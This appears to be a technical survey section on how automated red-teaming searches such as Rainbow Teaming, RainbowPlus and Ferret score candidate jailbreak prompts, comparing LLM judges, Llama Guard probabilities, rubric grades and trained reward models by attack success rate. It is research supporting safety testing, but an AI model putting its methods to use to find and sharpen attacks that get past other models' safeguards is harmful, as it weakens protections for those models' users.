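A scorer's outputs can agree well with people's ratings overall and still be useless for choosing an elite. In another invented example, people rate the harm of six responses, three from each of two cells, and a classifier scores the same six.

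| Cell | Human ratings | Classifier scores |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, slang | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Fraud, role play | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

A search only has to choose between responses in the same cell, and the classifier gives all of those the same score. The 0.98 correlation between the two sets of numbers therefore doesn't help the search choose.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public platform for comparing chatbots. Each prompt came with four responses from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg checked the top-scoring response for each prompt against reference ratings. The main measure, recovery, is

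$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

where each $Q$ is the average reference rating of the responses chosen by the judge, at random, or with perfect knowledge. Random choice gives 0% and perfect choice gives 100%.

Across all the responses, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings. The correlation fell to 0.27 when Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average to leave only the differences between responses to the same prompt. GPT-5 chose the best of the four responses for 32% of the prompts, compared with about 25% for random choice. Its choices captured 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

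Much of the overall correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference ratings came from agreement about which prompts had good responses in general. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference ratings. GPT-5 also used only about 20 distinct values and gave two responses to the same prompt identical scores 67% of the time, which made it even harder to choose between them.

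Easy cases can hide a judge's difficulty in separating similar responses. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each set, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at separating the similar responses. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the quality gap between the two chatbots being compared widened. A test set that mixes flat refusals with full compliance would make a harm scorer look better than it is in the same way.

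The judge model makes a large difference. On a sample of 500 prompts, Landesberg measured a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 69% for GPT-5.2, compared with 0.23 and 19% for Llama 3.3 70B.

Landesberg found that when GPT-5 compared responses directly instead of scoring them, ties fell from 60% to 4% and recovery rose from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs. In pairs where the scores had tied but the reference ratings had not, the comparisons were right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could evidently tell many of these responses apart, but its scores were too coarse to reflect the difference. The pairs included 500 easy ones, which makes the recovery figures higher than they would be on similar responses alone.

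That advantage disappeared in a second test, where the judge had to pick the best of four responses by comparing every possible pair.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery by scoring | Recovery by comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40 | 80% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26% | 12% |

Comparing every pair also used more than twice as many tokens. The samples are small, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but they don't support the idea that comparisons always choose better.

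Each decision in a Rainbow Teaming cell resembles Landesberg's first test because it compares one candidate with one elite, but an elite must win every comparison to stay in the cell. GPT-5's comparisons were right 66% of the time when the two responses were close in quality and 94% when they were far apart. Even at 94% accuracy, an elite has only a 54% chance of surviving ten clearly weaker challengers if the errors are independent ($0.94^{10} \approx 0.54$). Taking several votes per comparison reduces random errors but not a consistent bias.

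Scoring has a different weakness, because the search scores each response only once and keeps the number. A response that gets too high a score by mistake holds its cell until another candidate scores higher, and a response with the maximum score is never replaced. Repeated comparisons would probably remove such an elite sooner, but they could also remove good ones.

Landesberg's distinction partly justifies the way Rainbow Teaming uses Llama Guard. Choosing where to search only requires a score that separates weak cells from strong ones, even if it can't rank two similar responses. Replacing an elite requires that finer ranking. A classifier may be good enough to guide the search but too coarse to choose elites, in which case it makes sense to ignore its score when updating the archive. A score fine enough to separate similar responses within a cell could be used for both.

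## Scoring each response on its own

The pointwise score that takes the least compute uses no model. If a tester can state in advance exactly what a successful attack would produce, a few lines of code can check the response for it.

### Rules, where success can be written down

*ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a platform that sets an attacking system against a defending one over a shared target. The target's document store contains planted synthetic secrets, such as account numbers and override codes. If one of these appears in a response, the target has leaked it, and nobody has to work out whether the target invented a plausible account number. The tester can declare such strings as evidence markers before the run. A match settles the round without a call to the judge model, and the platform records which marker matched so that a person can check the verdict later. The judge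 model scores only the rounds that no marker settles.

The same approach works for any outcome that leaves a trace, such as an agent deleting a file without permission, but not for open-ended harm, such as how much a response would help someone commit fraud. Shen and colleagues leave those cases to the judge model and treat its scores as estimates. A simple string match can also miss a leak if the target paraphrases the secret.

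A marker gives only a yes or a no, so it can't reward a response that came close. Planting several secrets and counting how many appear would give a rough graded score. Shen and colleagues grade each round as a success, a partial success or a failure. A partial success means that the attack missed its declared objective but the target disclosed some other confidential material, so it doesn't show that the attack came close. A search that counted it as halfway to the objective could drift towards a different weakness.

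Rules can also correct a model's score. The search in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* uses one category score from OpenAI's moderation tool as its fitness, and multiplies it by 0.85 if the response looks like a refusal. A response counts as a refusal if it has one to four sentences, ends in a full stop or question mark, and matches one of 78 fixed patterns. The penalty is mild, so a refusal that the moderation tool scores at 0.80 drops to 0.68 and still ranks above an ordinary response at 0.65.

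A refusal check can also save money. If 80% of responses are plain refusals and the check detects them, a search can skip 80% of its calls to a more expensive scorer.

### Reading a probability from a safety classifier

For harms that no rule can define, the next cheapest option is a safety classifier. Llama Guard 3 is a language model trained to label a conversation "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, to list the categories of harm. In symbols, the fitness of a new prompt $x'$ in RainbowPlus is

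$$f(x') = P(\text{"unsafe"}).$$

The number comes from the way language models produce text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. SISL's *Llamaguard*, the documentation for a scorer in a red-teaming toolkit from the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory, shows how to use these probabilities. The scorer takes the conversation, appends the answer "unsafe" itself, and runs the classifier once over the whole text. If the appended answer consists of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the score is

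$$P(\text{"unsafe"}) = \exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid \text{conversation}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right).$$

In SISL's examples, a friendly offer of help scores about 0.00002 and the opening of a bomb-making answer scores 0.995. The classifier doesn't generate text, so random sampling doesn't affect the score.

RainbowPlus instead samples the classifier's answer at a temperature of 0.7 and requests the log-probability of each token. If the answer is "safe", the search can subtract its probability from 1 to get the probability of "unsafe", because Dang and colleagues treat the two labels as the only possible answers. Sampling the label then adds nothing useful, so appending the answer is the cleaner method.

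Appending a category code as well gives a score for one kind of harm. SISL gives the example of a response claiming that ibuprofen works against any illness, which scores 0.91 for specialised advice and 0.0002 for privacy violations. A response containing a credit card number scores 0.0007 and 0.996 on the same two categories. This kind of score would make a merely abusive response less likely to take the fraud cell in Rainbow Teaming's archive. However, Llama Guard 3's categories don't fully match the archive's, since it has no separate category for fraud or cybercrime. The classifier also lists violated categories one after another, so a category that belongs second in the list can get a low probability when the scorer puts it first.

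SISL also warns that Llama Guard sometimes flags a harmless response because the user's message was harmful. In red-teaming, nearly every message is meant to be harmful, so a search could reward alarming prompts even when the target handled them well. The scorer can replace the real prompt with "Hello!" to avoid this, but that removes context. For example, "Yes, that would work" may be harmful as an answer to a question about a weapon, but it looks harmless after a greeting.

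### False alarms when few attacks succeed

A classifier that looks accurate on a test set can still fill an archive with failed attacks. *RedTWIZ*, which attacked AI coding assistants in a 2025 competition, tested how well several classifiers detected malicious code in roughly 145 conversations. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious conversations that the classifier flagged.

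| Classifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, instructed but not trained for the task | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| CodeBERT, a small model trained for the task | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for the task | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Training on the right examples made up for the 8B model's much smaller size, and the team chose it because false alarms would have sent the attack planner after weaknesses that the target didn't have. These numbers and the accuracy figures in *RedTWIZ* imply that the 70B model flagged about 88% of the safe conversations and the 8B model about 15%.

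About 60% of the test conversations were malicious, far more than most searches can expect. Suppose that only 5% of candidates succeed and the 8B model makes errors at the same rates as before. It would flag 3.75% of candidates correctly and about 13.8% wrongly, so about one in five flagged candidates would be a real success. The true share is probably higher, because many failures in a search are plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. But a team needs to measure precision on candidates from its own search, because a balanced test set gives much too high an estimate.

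### What the threshold does in RainbowPlus

In symbols, RainbowPlus's rule for adding a candidate to its cell $G[z]$, with the threshold $\eta$ at 0.6 in the main experiments, is

$$G[z] \leftarrow G[z] \cup \{x' \mid f(x') > \eta\}.$$

RainbowPlus never removes a prompt from its archive. It draws parents uniformly from all stored prompts and chooses the next cell at random, so a prompt's score has no effect on the search once the prompt is stored. A candidate that scores 0.61 counts as much as one that scores 0.99, while one that scores 0.59 is discarded. In effect, the search turns a graded score into a yes-or-no test with an adjustable cut-off. Saturation therefore does little harm, but nothing pushes the search to improve on attacks that already pass.

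Dang and colleagues tested four thresholds against Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model, with 50 iterations of ten candidates each. The figures are averages over three runs. The last column is the number of kept prompts times the ASR, taken as the share of kept prompts that succeeded.

| Threshold $\eta$ | Prompts kept | ASR | Successful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 210 | 66.2% | about 139 |
| 0.4 | 159 | 81.3% | about 129 |
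| 0.6 | 133 | 89.0% | about 118 |
| 0.8 | 102 | 93.9% | about 96 |

Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the ASR by 28 percentage points but produced about 43 fewer working attacks. The rate rose because failures fell more sharply, from about 71 to 6. A team that wants both a high ASR and many working attacks can run the search with a low threshold, store the scores, and discard the weaker prompts at the end. The one drawback is that weak prompts will have served as parents during the search.

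The second test varied the number of candidates per iteration, with the threshold at 0.6.

| Candidates per iteration | Prompts kept | ASR | Successes per 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 80.4% | about 23 |
| 5 | 67 | 81.9% | about 22 |
| 10 | 120 | 90.8% | about 22 |
| 20 | 277 | 90.2% | about 25 |
| 30 | 429 | 87.3% | about 25 |

Dang and colleagues recommend ten candidates, where the ASR peaks. But the number of successes per candidate hardly changes, so larger batches yield more attacks roughly in proportion to the extra work. The peak may also be partly due to chance. Both tests included a run with ten candidates and a threshold of 0.6, and the ASR was 90.8% in one and 89.0% in the other, a larger difference than the one between ten and twenty candidates.

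### Was RainbowPlus faster because of its scorer?

Dang and colleagues also compared RainbowPlus with their own implementation of Rainbow Teaming on four targets from 2024, with 1,000 iterations per run. Rainbow Teaming kept 100 prompts in every case.

| Target | Rainbow Teaming, hours | RainbowPlus, hours | Prompts RainbowPlus kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.81 | 10.75 | 8,100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.82 | 4.80 | 6,370 |
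| Gemma 2 9B | 1.21 | 8.40 | 7,165 |
| Ministral 8B | 2.45 | 6.64 | 10,418 |

RainbowPlus finished sooner than the baseline algorithm on two targets and later on the other two. It generated 20 candidates per iteration, compared with the baseline's one, and was faster per candidate on all four targets, by a factor of roughly 3 to 37.

The scorer probably accounts for only part of that. A GPU can generate twenty responses together much faster than one at a time, so the larger batch alone would save a lot of time. The target could write up to 1,024 tokens per response and the classifier at most 16, which suggests that most of the time went into generating the responses. Shorter responses may also explain why the baseline run against Gemma 2 took only 1.21 hours, since only 3% to 14% of its prompts succeeded and refusals tend to be short.

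The baseline's judge was also much weaker than the original. To save memory on a single GPU, Dang and colleagues used each target model as its own pairwise judge, so the judge changed with the target and had 7 to 9 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. A model's safety training could affect how it compares harmful texts. Unlike the original judge, this one could answer only yes or no when asked whether the first response was more harmful, so a tie should produce a "no" instead of a forced choice. If Gemma 2 rarely answered "yes", the archive would have kept most of its starting prompts, and the low success rate would reflect a poor judge more than a flaw in pairwise comparison.

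The success rates aren't directly comparable either. RainbowPlus discards every attack that Llama Guard 3 1B scores at 0.6 or below, and Llama Guard 3 8B rates the rest. Its ASR is therefore the share of attacks passed by the smaller classifier that the larger one also counts as successful. The baseline has no such filter, so failed attacks stay in its archive and lower its rate.

The variant RainbowPlus-β allows a closer comparison because it reports only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. With starting prompts from Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful questions, it reached 95.6% against Ministral 8B, compared with 54.4% for the baseline. It still chose from about a hundred stored prompts per cell, whereas the baseline made only about ten attempts per cell.

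The same variant shows that thresholding the probability discards useful information. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the ASR was 71.1% for the whole archive, 73.1% for the prompts with the median score in each cell, and 88.7% for the top-scoring prompts. Higher-scoring prompts were therefore better attacks, at least as judged by a larger classifier of the same family.

An experiment to isolate the scorer's effect would have to keep one elite per cell and one candidate per iteration and change only the scoring method. Dang and colleagues did not run this experiment because they regard the larger archive and the independent scores as parts of a single design. A large archive needs scoring that takes little compute, but the same scoring also works with a small archive.

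The threshold may hurt performance against robust targets. On GPT-4.1 Nano, RainbowPlus succeeded on 6.0% of HarmBench's harmful requests, while AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack system that builds up a library of strategies, reached 20.5%. Dang and colleagues attribute the gap to the lack of a warm-up phase. Another possible reason is that few candidates passed 0.6, which left the search with few new parents. Dang and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.7 or higher for such targets, but this would discard even more of the near misses that the search could build on.

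### Partial credit from a rubric

A language model with a written rubric can give those near misses some credit. EvoFlint does this with its peak severity, the highest grade $g$, from 0 to 1, that an attack plan $s$ reaches in any turn $t$ of any trial $i$:

$$f_{\text{peak}}(s) = \max_{i,t}\; g_{i,t}.$$

Suppose two plans each get three trials of ten turns. The target refuses every turn of the first plan, so that plan scores 0. The second plan gets one response graded 0.5 and refusals on every other turn. Its maximum is 0.5, but its average over all 30 turns is only 0.017, barely above the first plan's. Scoring by the maximum clearly separates the two plans, so the search can keep working on the second.

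Qiao and colleagues score peak severity and success rate separately. One plan ranks above another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A plan that reliably draws mild violations and a plan that occasionally draws a severe one can therefore both be kept, because each is better on one measure.

The maximum grade is sensitive to errors, however. If the judge overrates 2% of responses and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one inflated grade in 30 is about 45%. Longer conversations also have more chances to reach a high maximum. One precaution would be to grade the highest-graded response again before accepting the plan, which takes only one more call.

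There is little evidence for the middle grades. Qiao and colleagues took their rubric from an earlier system, X-Teaming, whose developers found that its verdicts agreed with HarmBench's classifier 84.5% of the time. That figure measures agreement on whether an attack succeeded, so it doesn't establish that a response graded 3 is closer to success than one graded 2, a distinction the search relies on when its attacks are mostly failing. The experiments compare EvoFlint with other complete systems, not with a version that selects on success rate alone, so the case for peak severity rests mainly on reasoning rather than experiment. Partial credit doesn't guarantee progress either. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, EvoFlint succeeded on 91% of the cybercrime requests but none of the chemical and biological ones.

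A search can also miss partial successes when a filter blocks an attack before it reaches the target. Shen and colleagues generate the target's response anyway and score it without delivering it. A blocked attack that would have worked without the filter then scores higher than one the target would have refused, although its score may overstate the risk to real users.

### Using the whole distribution of grades

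A five-point rubric produces many ties, and the search can break some of them without another call. The judge model assigns a probability to each possible grade before it writes one. Suppose it gives 60% to grade 4 and 40% to grade 5. Its written answer will usually be 4, but its expected score is

$$0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 5 = 4.4.$$

A response with a 90% probability on grade 4 and 10% on grade 5 has an expected score of 4.1. Only the expected score distinguishes it from another response whose most likely grade is also 4.

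*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on pairs of responses with known human preferences. The expected score was more accurate than the most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons across models, prompts and datasets. The table gives the accuracy of models from that period on RewardBench, a public benchmark for judges, when they graded each response separately on a scale of 1 to 9.

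| Judge | All pairs, likeliest grade | All pairs, expected score | Safety pairs, likeliest grade | Safety pairs, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 75.7% | 79.6% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 73.4% | 76.6% |

The gains on safety pairs were smaller, at 1 to 4 percentage points, but came at no extra cost. Nearly all of the overall improvement for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely grades tied on 17% of pairs, and its expected scores picked the right response in 72% of those. A tie earns half a point in this test, so breaking ties accounts for about 3.7 points of GPT-4o's 4-point overall gain. Using a finer scale instead did not reduce ties, which rose to 20% when Wang and colleagues let GPT-4o use grades from 1 to 99.

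Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before grading can undo the benefit of expected scores. When GPT-4o did this, it concentrated its probability on fewer grades, and the average spread fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy with expected scores fell only slightly, from 88.0% to 87.4%, but Llama 3.1 8B's dropped from 79.3% to 72.7%. For a small judge like Llama, leaving out the reasoning therefore improves accuracy and reduces compute.

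Expected scores narrow the gap with pairwise judging but don't always close it. GPT-4o reached 90.5% when it compared the two responses in both orders. Llama 3.1 8B reached at most 76.8% when it was given both responses together, and did better when it scored them separately. This is a good reason for a team that can only afford a small judge to score responses one at a time.

Choosing the scale takes some testing. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranges, from 1–3 up to 1–100, with small judges on tasks such as summarisation, dialogue and translation. Each range was best for at least one of the 30 combinations of judge and dataset. With every range, expected scores usually agreed better with people than the most likely grades did.

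Calculating an expected score requires token probabilities, which some model providers don't offer. The score can instead be estimated by calling the judge several times and averaging the grades, but this is slow. With the 60–40 split above, the average of ten grades typically differs from the expected score of 4.4 by about 0.15.

### Log-odds for probabilities near 1

Classifier probabilities tend to crowd together at the top of the scale. The log-odds spread them out again:

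$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In log-odds, a probability of 0.999 becomes 6.9 and a probability of 0.9999 becomes 9.2, so a difference of 0.0009 becomes one of 2.3. If "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, the log-odds between them are the difference between the classifier's raw outputs for the two, before it converts them into probabilities.

Converting probabilities to log-odds preserves their order, so it doesn't affect a search that only checks which is larger, unless rounding has made two different probabilities equal. This can easily happen in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many models run in. Its largest value below 1 is about 0.996, so 0.999 and 0.9999 both round to exactly 1. Log-odds computed from the raw outputs stay distinct. They also make it practical to require a minimum margin, because no single margin on the probability scale works both near 0.5 and near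 1. For example, a candidate might replace an elite only if its log-odds are at least 1 higher.

### Errors that finer numbers leave in place

Neither refinement changes what the scorer measures. Log-odds still measure the classifier's confidence, not how severe the harm is, and expected scores still saturate once the judge puts all its probability on grade 5.

The probabilities may also be unreliable. When a judge gives grade 5 a probability of 40%, that grade may not be correct 40% of the time, and Liu and colleagues note that their tests don't show that their judges' probabilities are accurate in this way. A search can tolerate this error if it only ranks responses, but not if it relies on a fixed threshold. A score of 0.6 from one classifier may correspond to 0.8 from another, so a team that changes its classifier has to reset the threshold.

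Averaging several judges helps less than one might hope, because they make similar mistakes. Liu and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.78 between the errors of six small judges from different developers. If $n$ judges have errors of equal size with correlation $\rho$, the typical error of their average, relative to that of one judge, is

$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

Scoring every response with six judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.78 would reduce the typical error by only about 10%, compared with 59% if their errors were independent.

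## Training a reward model on past judgments

Any search that uses a pairwise judge can log which of two responses the judge rated more harmful. A team can train a reward model on that log to give any single response a score, which the search can store and reuse. Because the model is trained on comparisons, it may also learn distinctions that a judge makes when it compares two responses but not when it grades each one alone.

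### From comparisons to a number

A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer outputs one number, $r$, instead of probabilities for the next token. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the standard formula for turning these numbers into preferences, the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that response 1 beats response 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

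Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the logged verdicts as probable as possible, by minimising the average over all pairs of

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}}).$$

This loss is 0.13 if the winner leads by 2, 0.69 if the scores are level, and 2.13 if the winner trails by 2. Pairs the model ranks wrongly therefore change the model the most.

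*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a reward model is trained on pairs but scores each response independently. It therefore can't favour the first or second position, and its preferences can't be circular, because numerical scores always have an order. Training also averages out some of the judge's random errors. Suppose a judge correctly prefers one kind of response to another in 75% of similar pairs. The loss is lowest when their scores differ by $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, so the model ranks the two kinds correctly even though a quarter of the judgments were wrong. A consistent bias doesn't average out, and the model learns it as if it were part of what makes a response harmful.

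The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A score of 3 therefore doesn't show whether an attack worked, and setting a threshold like RainbowPlus's would require labelled examples. If every training pair comes from a single cell, the loss also doesn't determine how scores in one cell compare with those in another. The model could add 5 to every score in the fraud cell, leave the self-harm scores unchanged, and fit the data equally well. A search that used such scores to find its weakest cells could pick the wrong ones.

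### Ferret's 24,000 pairs

Ferret generates five candidates at a time for the cell it is working on. To build a training set, Pala and colleagues ran this search with Mistral 7B as the judge and Llama Guard as a second scorer, and sorted the five candidates and the cell's elite from most to least harmful. They then paired each response with the next one down. Suppose the order is

$$c_2,\; c_4,\; c_1,\; \text{elite},\; c_5,\; c_3.$$

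The pairs are $c_2$ over $c_4$, $c_4$ over $c_1$, $c_1$ over the elite, the elite over $c_5$, and $c_5$ over $c_3$. Repeating this gave 24,000 pairs. All six responses belong to one cell, so the scores can't be compared across cells, and Ferret still uses Llama Guard 2 to choose where to search.

Six responses form 15 pairs, but Ferret uses only the five pairs of neighbours in the order. Neighbours tend to be the most similar, so training on them teaches the model fine distinctions, but a judge is also most likely to misorder them. The pair with the most reliable label, $c_2$ over $c_3$, never appears. Training on all 15 pairs might work better and would be worth testing, since it needs no further judging.

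Pala and colleagues don't explain how they combined the judge's verdicts and Llama Guard's scores into a single ranking. In one of Ferret's own scorers, the judge only removes candidates that lose to the elite, and Llama Guard ranks the rest. If they built the training lists the same way, much of the dataset would reflect Llama Guard's rankings, which the search already had.

They trained Llama 3 8B on these pairs with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. They set aside 10% of the pairs for validation and made three passes through the rest. They don't report how many of the validation pairs the model ranked correctly, which would have been the most direct test of whether it had learned the judges' preferences. The model also reads the attack prompt along with the response, whereas the judge sees only the responses, so the model could learn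 to reward alarming prompts.

*FERRET* trained its reward model with the standard loss, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$, where $r$ is the model's output at the last token of each text. This loss gives a narrow win the same weight as a clear one. The paper doesn't state which loss it used, but the training command released with it runs the reward-model stage of LlamaFactory (2024), a widely used fine-tuning tool, and the trainer for that stage computes this loss.

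### Four scorers in the same search

Pala and colleagues compared four ways of choosing among the five candidates and the elite:

- **Llama Guard:** the highest "unsafe" probability from Llama Guard 2 wins.
- **Judge:** Mistral 7B drops the candidates that lose to the elite, then compares the rest in a knockout.
- **Judge and Llama Guard:** Mistral 7B drops the losers, and Llama Guard 2 picks the best of the rest.
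- **Reward model:** the highest score from the trained 8B model wins.

The archive had 110 cells, one for each combination of 11 risk categories and 10 attack styles, so one percentage point is about one prompt. The two baselines are versions of Rainbow Teaming that use the same Mistral judge and one candidate at a time. The target models date from 2023 and 2024.

| Search | Llama 2-chat 7B, by Llama Guard 2 | Llama 2-chat 7B, by GPT-4 | Llama 3-Instruct 8B, by Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3-Instruct 8B, by GPT-4 |
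|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 49% | 92% | 60% | 90% |
| Rainbow Teaming with category filter | 89% | 81% | 92% | 80% |
| Ferret, Llama Guard | 100% | 78% | 100% | 76% |
| Ferret, judge | 97% | 75% | 99% | 89% |
| Ferret, judge and Llama Guard | 94% | 91% | 95% | 80% |
| Ferret, reward model | 95% | 95% | 94% | 89% |

Llama Guard 2's evaluations can't show which scorer is best, because every version of the search already uses the model to choose cells, and all but plain Rainbow Teaming use it to filter candidates by category. It also helped label the reward model's training data. GPT-4 is the only held-out evaluator here. The Llama Guard scorer's result drops from perfect to 78% and 76% when GPT-4 is the evaluator. Pala and colleagues suspect overfitting, as Samvelyan and colleagues did in their similar experiment.

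The reward model has the best GPT-4 result of the four on Llama 2, 20 points above the judge, and ties with the judge on Llama 3. Such differences can be unstable. Moving from the filtered baseline to Ferret's judge keeps the same judge but raises the number of candidates from one to five, and the GPT-4 figure falls by 6 points on Llama 2 and rises by 9 on Llama 3. The reward model's 4-point lead over the combined scorer on Llama 2 is therefore too small to be strong evidence that it is the better scorer.

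The reward model's advantage was clearest in the specialised-advice category, which covers risky medical, legal and financial advice. GPT-4 counted seven of the reward model's ten prompts as successful on Llama 2 and eight on Llama 3, compared with three and two for the Llama Guard scorer and four and five for the judge. A trained model can beat the judge that labelled its data if it averages out the judge's random errors. This one also learned from Llama Guard and started from a newer base model, and Pala and colleagues don't test which of these factors caused the improvement.

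### What the headline gain measures

*FERRET* reports a 46% improvement over Rainbow Teaming, by which it means a rise of 46 percentage points, from 49% to 95%, in the attack success rate on Llama 2 as measured by Llama Guard 2. Most of this gain is unrelated to the reward model. Llama Guard 2 counts only responses that violate their cell's risk category, so adding the category filter raised the rate to 89% with Rainbow Teaming's own judge and still only one candidate at a time.

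The remaining 6 points combine the effects of a new scorer and of using five candidates instead of one. On Llama 3 the corresponding gain is 2 points. When GPT-4 judges the attacks, ignoring categories, Ferret with the reward model scores 3 points above plain Rainbow Teaming on Llama 2 and 1 point below it on Llama 3. It beats the filtered baseline by 14 points on Llama 2 and 9 on Llama 3. The filtered baseline is the fairer comparison for a team that needs its archive to cover every category.

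The choice of iteration also adds uncertainty. For each search, Pala and colleagues report the highest Llama Guard 2 figure reached in 2,000 iterations and the GPT-4 figure from the same iteration. If a search had begun to overfit to Llama Guard 2, the GPT-4 figure could already have fallen by the time the Llama Guard 2 figure peaked. Comparing GPT-4 figures at a fixed iteration would have been cleaner.

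### Time and model size

Pala and colleagues also timed the reward-model version against Rainbow Teaming with the filter.

| ASR to reach | Rainbow Teaming with filter | Ferret with reward model | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% by Llama Guard 2 | 202 minutes | 112 minutes | 44.6% |
| 90% by Llama Guard 2 | 352 minutes | 299 minutes | 15.2% |
| 65% by GPT-4 | 176 minutes | 73 minutes | 58.3% |
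| 80% by GPT-4 | 440 minutes | 416 minutes | 5.5% |

The advantage is large early in a run and small near the end. Some of it comes from generating more candidates per iteration, which also made the search improve faster early on when the reward model was the same. The other three scorers have no published timings, so the table can't show how much faster a reward model is than a judge in the same search. The table also leaves out the time spent collecting the pairs and training the model.

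A smaller reward model would take less compute, but Ferret's attacks succeeded less often with one. Its attack success rate, as judged by Llama Guard 2, peaked at 84% with a 0.5-billion-parameter base model, 90% with Gemma 2B, 89% with phi-2 and 95% with Llama 3 8B. The 84% was below the filtered baseline's 89%, even though Ferret had five candidates to choose from. The base models come from different developers, so size may not be the only cause of the differences.

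Model size may also matter less when the task is narrow. *RedTWIZ* reports that, when trained to detect malicious code, the base version of the text classifier ModernBERT reached 76% accuracy and the large version 67%. The training set had only about 1,300 conversations, which gives a larger model little to learn from.

### When training pays for itself

At five pairs per sorted list, 24,000 pairs need

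$$\frac{24{,}000}{5} = 4{,}800$$

lists. If each iteration produces one list, that takes 2.4 runs of 2,000 iterations. *FERRET* also lists a batch size of 10, however, and if each iteration sorted ten lists, 480 iterations would have been enough, or about a quarter of a run. Either figure is a minimum, because the filters remove some candidates and so shorten the lists.

The timings give a rough break-even point. The filtered baseline took 440 minutes to reach 80% by GPT-4, so a full run takes at least that long. Collecting the data would then take at least 1,056 minutes on the first reading and 106 on the second. The reward-model search saved 53 minutes in reaching 90% by Llama Guard 2. Even if the reward model accounts for that entire saving, recovering the collection time would take about 20 searches on the first reading and two on the second, not counting training time.

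A team that has already run a search with a pairwise judge can train on those judgments instead of collecting new ones. In a Rainbow Teaming run of 32,000 candidates, the similarity filter removes about 24%, leaving roughly 24,000 comparisons between a candidate and an elite. The log of one such run therefore contains about as many pairs as Ferret's dataset, if the team kept the losing responses.

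The table below estimates how many lists a search must process before an 8B reward model has saved the compute used to make it. As before, it assumes four calls per comparison at 1,100 tokens each. Picking the best of six responses takes the judge five comparisons, and sorting all six takes about ten. The reward model reads 500 tokens for each of the five new responses, and training takes three times as much compute per token as scoring. The estimate leaves out the compute for generating candidates and responses.

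| Source of the 24,000 pairs | Replacing a 7B judge | Replacing a 70B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 lists sorted only for training | about 23,000 lists | about 11,000 lists |
| Verdicts from earlier searches | about 12,000 lists | about 1,000 lists |

A run that handles ten lists per iteration handles 20,000 lists in total. With a 70B judge and an existing log, the reward model would save as much compute as it took to build within the first 100 iterations. With a 7B judge and new sorts, that would take slightly more than a full run, so a team that plans a single search with a small judge has little reason to train a reward model.

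### Errors copied from the judge

A reward model that imitates its judge perfectly also copies the judge's mistakes, and agreement with the judge can hide them. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026), by Liu, Kemik and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, shows how. It describes a system that trains an attacking model against a financial-services guardrail, with Claude Opus 4.8 scoring the responses. As a possible replacement for Opus, the team trained Laya, a 421-million-parameter classifier, on 48,538 of Opus's logged judgments. These were labels on single responses rather than comparisons, but a model trained on them inherits errors in the same way.

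Training raised Laya's agreement with Opus on held-out attacks from 52.7% to 92.3%. Judging from the precision and recall figures, Opus labelled about 21% of the responses as policy violations, so a scorer that always answered "no violation" would have agreed with Opus about 79% of the time. The held-out attacks came from the same runs as the training data, so agreement could be lower in a new run. Still, Laya caught 84% of the violations that Opus flagged and took a median of 27 milliseconds per response.

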